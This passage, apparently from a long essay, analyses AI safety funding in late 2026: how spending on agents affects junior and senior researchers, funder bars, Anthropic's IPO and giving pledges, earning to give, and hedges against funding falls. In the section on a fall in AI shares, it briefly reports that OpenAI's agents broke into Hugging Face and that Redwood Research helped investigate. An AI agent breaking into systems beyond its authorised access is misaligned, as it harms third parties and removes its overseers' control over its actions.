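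Over 250 working days, $2,400 a day comes to $600,000 a year, five times the $120,000 grant of the researcher described at the start. If all of the field's roughly 600 technical workers in 2025 spent at that rate, agents would cost $360 million a year, slightly more than Coefficient committed to technical safety, security and field-building in 2025. A field that can pay its salaries could be short of money again if its researchers used agents as much as OpenAI's do. Donated computing would cover some of the cost. Nvidia has promised computing it values at $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents.

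High spending per researcher could mean that money is replacing researchers, or that each researcher now needs more money to be useful. In the second case, money and people would depend more on each other. MATS's interviewees said that senior engineers got much more out of agents than juniors did, because senior engineers notice badly designed code and juniors often accept it. According to Newsroom America, METR concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. This does not settle which explanation is right, because Anthropic's researchers and agents work together, and the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

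The signs that AI is replacing workers are clearer for juniors. Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, told the journalist Stephanie Palazzolo in July that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. His view may be biased because OpenAI sells the model, but the company also seems to be planning for fewer interns. The employers MATS interviewed expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years.

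#### Different effects on juniors and supervisors

It therefore makes sense to split the model's workers into supervisors and juniors. Suppose research needs supervision and routine work in equal shares, with σ = 1 between them, and that agents can fully replace juniors in the routine work. The field has 100 supervisors, 400 juniors, and agents doing as much as another 400 juniors. If a donor leaves and the field halves its spending on agents, routine work falls from 800 units to 600. With less routine work being done, one more junior becomes about 15% more valuable and one more supervisor about 13% less valuable.

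The break-even donation also behaves differently for a junior in this position. It is simply:

yearly cost of agents that could do the same work − salary

If those agents would cost $200,000 a year and the junior earns $80,000, the figure is $120,000 both before and after the fall in funding. If they would cost $50,000, it is −$30,000, and the field would gain by buying the agents whether or not funding fell. For juniors whose work agents can do, the price and quality of agents matter more than the state of funding. The earlier result still holds for supervisors, whose value relative to a dollar falls by 25% in this example.

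Agents may also make a fall in funding less damaging to careers. An organisation can cut its spending on agents in a day, and restore it as quickly, instead of laying off researchers who may not come back. This only helps those who already spend a lot on agents, which an independent researcher on a small grant probably does not.

### Measurements that would settle it

After each round, funders could publish how much more money they would have needed to support the next tenth of applications below their cutoff, and how those applications scored. If another $10 million would have gone to projects nearly as good as the ones they funded, money is the limit, whereas a steep drop in scores means that good projects are scarce. Funders would need to count separately the applications they had no time to examine, since those point to a shortage of grantmakers. One reader of Muehlhauser's post suggested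 that Coefficient tell the Survival and Flourishing Fund which of the post's reasons applied to each organisation, which would be useful even if the information stayed private.

Employers could keep a similar record of unfilled posts. For every post open longer than six months, they would note the role, the salary, the number of applicants who met the requirements, and whether the post was already funded. A funded post that stays empty is evidence of a shortage of people at that salary. If raising the salary by 30% fills it, money was part of the problem. When an employer turns away a good candidate for lack of budget, that is evidence of a shortage of money.

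A survey could also ask every employer in the field a version of Christiano's question, namely how much extra yearly funding would make up for losing its latest hire in each role. Employers that rely on donors might exaggerate their need for staff or money, depending on who is asking. A funder could reduce this by offering real choices, such as a seconded research manager or $200,000, and honouring a few randomly chosen answers.

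Measuring the value of agents requires an experiment. A funder with 40 similar grantees could randomly choose half to receive $100,000 each to spend on agents, give the other half $100,000 each towards another researcher, and have outside reviewers judge the work a year later without knowing which group produced it. METR has pointed out that comparisons of people with and without AI help are difficult to organise, but a large funder is well placed to run one because it is giving out the money anyway. It would have to repeat the experiment often, since agents succeeded at 23% of OpenAI's shorter tasks in March and at twice as many by October.

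## How expected future funding should enter the decision

An AI safety researcher aged 35 may work for another 30 years, so one bad year for grants is about 3% of their remaining career. The choice between staying, switching causes and earning to give should depend on the funding they expect over all the years they would spend in each job. A bad year matters more to someone who cannot pay the rent during it, but savings or a temporary job can solve that without a career change.

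### Temporary and permanent falls

A fall in funding is temporary if the money comes back while the people who lost it can still use it. Open Philanthropy's pause in November 2022 was temporary because the capital still existed and the organisation was deciding how to spend it, whereas the loss of the FTX founders' fortune was permanent.

We can estimate how much a loss of capital reduces grants from the spending rates that Open Philanthropy used in 2023. Assuming a 5% real return, these were 8% of initial capital a year for 20 years, or 5.5% a year for 50 years. Each $1 billion of lost capital therefore reduces grants by about $80 million a year on the 20-year plan, or $55 million on the 50-year plan. Moskovitz's fortune fell by about $9 billion in the year to November 2022, which would reduce grants across all the causes he supports by $720 million or $495 million a year. If 30% of those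 grants would have gone to longtermist work, it loses roughly $215 million or $150 million a year.

A $100 million fall in funding in the first year can lead to very different losses over time. If a fund keeps its capital but misses $100 million of income in one year, the loss is only $8 million a year when spread over 20 years. Losing a donor who would have given $100 million every year for 20 years is equivalent to losing about $1.25 billion of capital.

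The Long-Term Future Fund had too little capital to spread a loss like this over time, but its managers still cared how long the drop in donations would last. In 2023, one of them thought the fund would have to consider shrinking or closing if donations of $100,000 a month or less became normal, but did not expect that to happen.

Workers often can't tell at the time which kind of fall has happened. Meta's shares more than tripled between their low in November 2022 and the end of 2023, while FTX never reopened. A worker could not have counted on Meta's recovery, because investors who were sure of it would already have bought the shares and pushed up the price. After a fall in share prices, it is sensible to assume that the lost capital will not return, though prices could later rise or fall a long way.

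### Lowering the bar in advance

A funder that expects its bar to be lower in future has a reason to lower it now. Otherwise it rejects good projects today and spends the same money later on worse ones. If the bar in t years will be b on average, and savings earn a real return of r a year, the funder should support any project now whose value per dollar is above:

b × (1 + r)^t

Suppose the bar is 10 units today and the funder expects it to be 5 in three years. At a 5% annual return, the funder should now fund anything above about 5.8 units. Spending more today leaves less for later, which raises the future bar, so the right bar for today is somewhat higher than 5.8.

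Coefficient Giving's $1 billion for GiveWell in 2026 is an example of this reasoning. Open Philanthropy applied it in the opposite direction in early 2023, when it set its funding bar higher than its capital required and hoped other funders would arrive before its own money ran out.

A fund can only spend early what it already has, though. During the 2023 shortage, a Long-Term Future Fund manager estimated that a dollar was worth about 40% more then than it would be a few months later. By that estimate, the fund should have moved spending from winter to summer, but it had no reserve and could not plan around gifts that nobody had promised.

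One donor asked why the fund did not pay half of each grant and raise the rest in three months. A defender of the fund replied that people with three months of income would spend much of it looking for jobs, and that some would leave for universities or companies. These are real drawbacks, but the donor could fairly answer that 14 researchers on awkward terms might achieve more than ten on good ones.

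The expected money may also never arrive, as happened in 2022. A funder that has lowered its bar must then raise it again, and the people it hired at the lower bar lose their jobs. The funder can limit the damage by spending the extra money on things with a fixed end, such as computing time or a one-year study. Someone offered a job that depends on money the funder only expects to receive should ask whether the project would have passed the original, higher bar.

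### The outlook in December 2026

Nan Ransohoff, who works on public goods at the payments company Stripe, estimated in May 2026 that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees held about $370 billion for philanthropy. The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that she expected this to provide $37 billion in donations a year if they gave away 10% annually, and perhaps $100 billion if valuations doubled and they gave faster.

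Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, gave a similar figure of about $40 billion a year in an interview, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). He was restating Ransohoff's model, with the same condition about spending 10% a year. Asked how large Coefficient might become, he said it had "basically no idea", because Anthropic's donors are individuals who will each decide for themselves.

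Part of the forecast has since come true. Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, and they began trading the next day (Anthropic, 2026). *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the sale raised a record $81.3 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion.

Anthropic has put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, and it matches shares that employees pledge to charity. TechCrunch estimated that the fund, the employees' pledges and the match were together worth $156 billion at about $95 a share. All three consist of shares, so their value changes every day. The table applies TechCrunch's method to other share prices.

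| Share price | Date | Public Benefit Fund | Fund, pledges and match |
|---|---|---|---|
| $73.85 | low in late November | $63 billion | $121 billion |
| $83 | offer price, 18 November | $70 billion | $136 billion |
| $114.44 | morning of 4 December | $97 billion | $188 billion |

AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026) reports the November low. *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026), from the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻, reports the December price and a record of $124.17 earlier the same morning. Expected donations therefore grew by about $67 billion in under two weeks, although no one promised any more shares.

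Anthropic's seven founders have separately pledged to give away 80% of their own shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price. In October, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) valued the same pledge at the price from the latest private sale. Anthropic's filing describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent that do not legally bind the founders. Breaking a public promise would hurt their reputations, which makes them more likely to keep it, but they could wait decades or choose causes unrelated to AI.

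Nobody knows what share of the expected funding will go to AI safety. If it were 5%, a figure made up for illustration, the amount AI safety received each year would depend heavily on how fast the donors gave.

| Share of $370 billion given each year | Total giving | AI safety's 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | $5.6 billion | $280 million |
| 5% | $18.5 billion | $925 million |
| 10% | $37 billion | $1.85 billion |

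The amount in the last row would double the AI safety funding expected for 2026. The amount in the first row would add about 15%, which would help, but one existing donor could easily cancel it out by cutting back.

### How the forecast could fail

#### A fall in AI shares

The Next Web points out that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly relies on money that rises and falls with those companies' valuations. It gives the example of Redwood Research, a safety group that received $36 million from Coefficient in November 2025. OpenAI had Redwood help investigate how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Most of Coefficient's money came from Facebook, but much of the future funding will come from shares in the companies that such groups examine.

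Existing donors are also exposed to a fall in Anthropic's share price. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, notes that Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic and that he and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit last year. Investors widely treat Anthropic's listing as a proxy for AI shares in general, according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s Post-Debut Stumble Delivers Reality Check for AI Trade* (2026). A fall in AI shares would probably reduce several donors' wealth at once, as the market falls of 2022 did.

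The Next Web also argues that a fall in AI shares would strengthen the case for scrutiny just as the budget for it shrank. Whether the case would be stronger depends on why the shares fell. The need for outside safety work would grow if investors sold after a serious accident, or if struggling companies cut their own safety teams. But if investors sold because progress had slowed, dangerous systems might be further away and the field would have more time.

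#### Slow or redirected giving

Most Anthropic staff cannot sell or give away the bulk of their shares until the spring of 2027. The founders may have to wait until November 2027, although they can release some shares earlier. The Public Benefit Fund has not announced a timetable for payouts.

Donors may then give slowly. In a July debate with Berger about the forecast, published in Asterisk as *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Stanford political theorist Rob Reich said that rich people in earlier waves of philanthropy gave away only about 1–1.5% a year. He also criticised donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts that give donors an immediate tax deduction and never require a payout. Berger thought these accounts paid out around 20% a year on average. Reich replied that an average hides people who leave the money there for life. His objection is fair because most of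 these donors will be young and busy.

There is also a good argument for giving faster. Reich accepted that people who expect AI to transform the world soon have a reason to spend before it does. Some of these donors have thought about AI risk for years and will need little persuading.

The money may also go to other causes. Berger said in July that roughly half of it belonged to the OpenAI Foundation, which chooses its own grants. Anthropic's early gifts as a company include $50 million for charities around San Francisco, $200 million for work on AI and jobs, and $150 million for a program that places young workers in nonprofits. Pollard reports that global health and animal welfare groups are also preparing to ask Anthropic's employees for money.

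#### Donors who avoid critics

Donors who own Anthropic shares could lose money if AI companies face strict limits, so they may prefer to fund research that the company can use, even without being asked. A group that wants to halt the development of advanced AI might therefore receive little of the new money, even if total AI safety funding triples.

This is a risk rather than an established pattern. Anthropic employs about 5,300 people with varied opinions, and some may support groups that criticise it. The company itself has given $40 million this year to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, but it already shared that group's aims, so the gift is weak evidence of how it would treat opponents. Anyone planning a career in a pressure group should use a more pessimistic funding forecast than someone planning technical research.

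### A worked example

These possibilities suggest planning for several levels of funding. Suppose AI safety funding has a 20% chance of halving, a 50% chance of staying the same and a 30% chance of tripling. Let K be funding relative to today. As in the earlier model at σ = 1, the value of a dollar is proportional to K^(−1/2), so a dollar does half as much good if funding quadruples.

The average level of funding is 1.5 times today's. Someone who plans for that average would value a future dollar at 1.5^(−1/2), or 0.82 of a dollar today. The correct method is to work out the value in each case and then take the average:

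0.2 × 1.41 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.58 = 0.96

Planning on average funding underestimates the value of future donations, because it understates how much more a dollar is worth if funding halves. Even if there is a good chance of a funding boom, a saved dollar keeps almost all of its expected value.

The same example gives a break-even donation for the average worker described earlier, who is worth $200,000 of funding today and has a $100,000 salary. A worker's value rises with the square root of K, so it averages 1.16 times today's value. The break-even donation is then:

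$200,000 × 1.16/0.96 − $100,000 ≈ $143,000

The break-even donation is currently $100,000, so this outlook favours direct work more than today's conditions do. But someone who planned on average funding would calculate a break-even donation of $200,000, which is far too high. A worker who could donate $170,000 a year would then wrongly stay in direct work. This assumes the number of workers stays the same. If the workforce grows along with funding, the break-even donation will rise by less.

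### People paid in AI company shares

Two donors might each expect to give $100,000 a year on average, one from a steady salary and the other from shares that rise and fall with the field's funding.

| Funding | Chance | Steady gift | Its value in today's dollars | Share-based gift | Its value in today's dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves | 20% | $100,000 | $141,000 | $33,000 | $47,000 |
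| Stays the same | 50% | $100,000 | $100,000 | $67,000 | $67,000 |
| Triples | 30% | $100,000 | $58,000 | $200,000 | $115,000 |
| Average | | $100,000 | $96,000 | $100,000 | $77,000 |

The steady donor does about 24% more good, because the donor whose donations follow AI shares gives most when extra money is least useful to the field. If a dollar loses value faster, in proportion to 1/K, the advantage rises to 50%. In the example, someone whose donations follow AI shares would have to donate about $176,000 to break even, instead of $143,000.

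An employee of an AI company could lose their job, much of their wealth and the value of their planned donations in the same month that safety groups lose their funding. They can reduce this risk by selling shares when the rules allow and holding other assets instead. *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading. A donor-advised fund may be better for shares that someone has already decided to donate, because American donors can give shares that have risen in value without paying capital gains tax. The fund can then sell the shares and keep the proceeds in cash until the field needs them.

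They should not give up an employer's match to do this. Canelakes reports that Anthropic adds three shares for every one that longer-serving employees pledge. That match quadruples the gift, which matters much more than a 24% difference from timing.

One argument for keeping the shares is that AI companies may be worth most when their systems are advancing fastest, which may also be when safety work matters most. In the example, the two donors would do equal good if a dollar were about twice as valuable in the boom as the funding level alone implies. That is possible, but relying on it seems risky because a boom could come from good products that add little danger.

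### Career delay and transformative AI

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Reich considered the possibility that something like it is ten years away, drawing on remarks by the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Nobody knows the date, but a plan to earn a high salary by 2040 does less for AI safety if the decisive years come before then.

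The next table shows the total that two people could donate before that point. The engineer from the earlier example gives $125,000 a year. The newcomer starts on a salary of $120,000, which rises by 10% a year, and gives away a fifth of it.

| Years until transformative AI | Experienced engineer | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $375,000 | $79,000 |
| 5 | $625,000 | $147,000 |
| 10 | $1.25 million | $382,000 |

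If the newcomer has to study for two years first, the five-year total falls from $147,000 to $79,000. The last donations may also achieve little, because a research group needs time to hire people and finish a project. Someone who expects transformative AI within five years should therefore consider earning to give mainly if they can already get the well-paid job. A newcomer to research faces a delay too, so the fair comparison is between how soon they could donate and how soon they could do useful safety work.

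Funders can respond to short timelines by spending faster. A fund that needs to last only ten years can spend about 13% of its capital each year, compared with 8% for one that needs to last 20. It could therefore lose 38% of its capital and still give away as much each year as it would have under a 20-year plan. A researcher might keep their grant through a large fall in the donor's wealth, as long as the donor also thinks that the next ten years matter most.

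### Ways to hedge

Personal savings are the simplest protection against a funding gap. People who relied on the Long-Term Future Fund in 2023 faced about ten months of scarce funding, and someone spending $4,000 a month could have covered that period with $40,000 in savings. That is a lot for a new researcher on a short grant to save. Funders could help by setting stipends high enough for grantees to save part of them, rather than at the minimum grantees need.

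Organisations can keep reserves. A group that costs $1 million a year might hold $500,000, enough to run for six months or to close in an orderly way. In the worked example, a dollar kept for a year at a 2% real return is worth about as much as 97.5 cents spent today, so holding a reserve costs little on average. The reserve is worth far more if funding halves, provided the group has not invested it in technology shares. Some funders may give less to groups with reserves, which would punish careful groups, so it helps to agree on the reserve's size with funders beforehand.

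Workers can also choose moves that are easy to reverse. A researcher might take a year's leave, or a fixed-term job testing AI models at a company, and keep in touch with former colleagues. For people joining the field because of the expected AI money, a secure job is likewise worth keeping until a funder has made a written offer. One forum commenter recalled people leaving well-paid jobs to start safety organisations when the Future Fund was growing, and guessed that perhaps hundreds made costly career changes they would not have made without FTX's money, though nobody has counted them.

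Finally, people outside the field can promise to donate if funding falls. If 200 people each promised $20,000, the pledges would total $4 million, almost exactly the funding gap that the Long-Term Future Fund reported in August 2023. In the worked example, a dollar donated only if funding halves does about 48% more good than one donated regardless.

This hedge does the most good per dollar but is the easiest to abandon, since the donors may be losing their own jobs when funding falls. It needs an objective trigger, such as a one-third fall in total AI safety grants over a year, and a recipient chosen in advance. Putting the money in a donor-advised fund beforehand guarantees that it will go to charity, although the donors could still choose a cause other than AI safety. They should also set a date by which they will give the money even if the trigger hasn't been met, particularly if they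 expect transformative AI soon.

For someone living on a grant, personal savings should come first, because a person without savings cannot wait for help from a reserve or from someone who has promised it.

### Signals that should change a plan

A week's movement in Anthropic's share price is a poor reason to change careers. Several slower developments would be better reasons:

- **Gifts after the spring of 2027.** If most employees have been free to sell for a year and AI safety groups have received little, the chance of funding tripling is lower than it looked.
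- **Binding transfers by the founders.** Shares that they irrevocably give to a charity count for much more than a pledge, especially if the charity has a record of funding AI safety.
- **Higher bars at several funders.** One closure may have its own causes, but if three large funders raise their bars and expect to keep them there, the fall is probably lasting.
- **A long fall in AI shares.** If prices halve and stay low for a year, donors will probably cut their yearly budgets even if they are still rich.
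- **Fewer grants to critics of AI companies.** If groups campaigning for binding limits shrink while technical research grows, people in those groups should look for independent donors early.
- **Shorter or longer timelines.** Someone who comes to expect transformative AI in three years should drop a plan that begins with two years of training. If they come to expect it in 30, that training looks much more worthwhile.

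The reasons funders give for rejecting a worker also matter. If two or three funders approve similar projects but tell the worker that theirs is not strong enough, a recovery in funding may not help much. If they praise the work but say they have run out of money, the worker has a good reason to live on savings for a few months and apply again.
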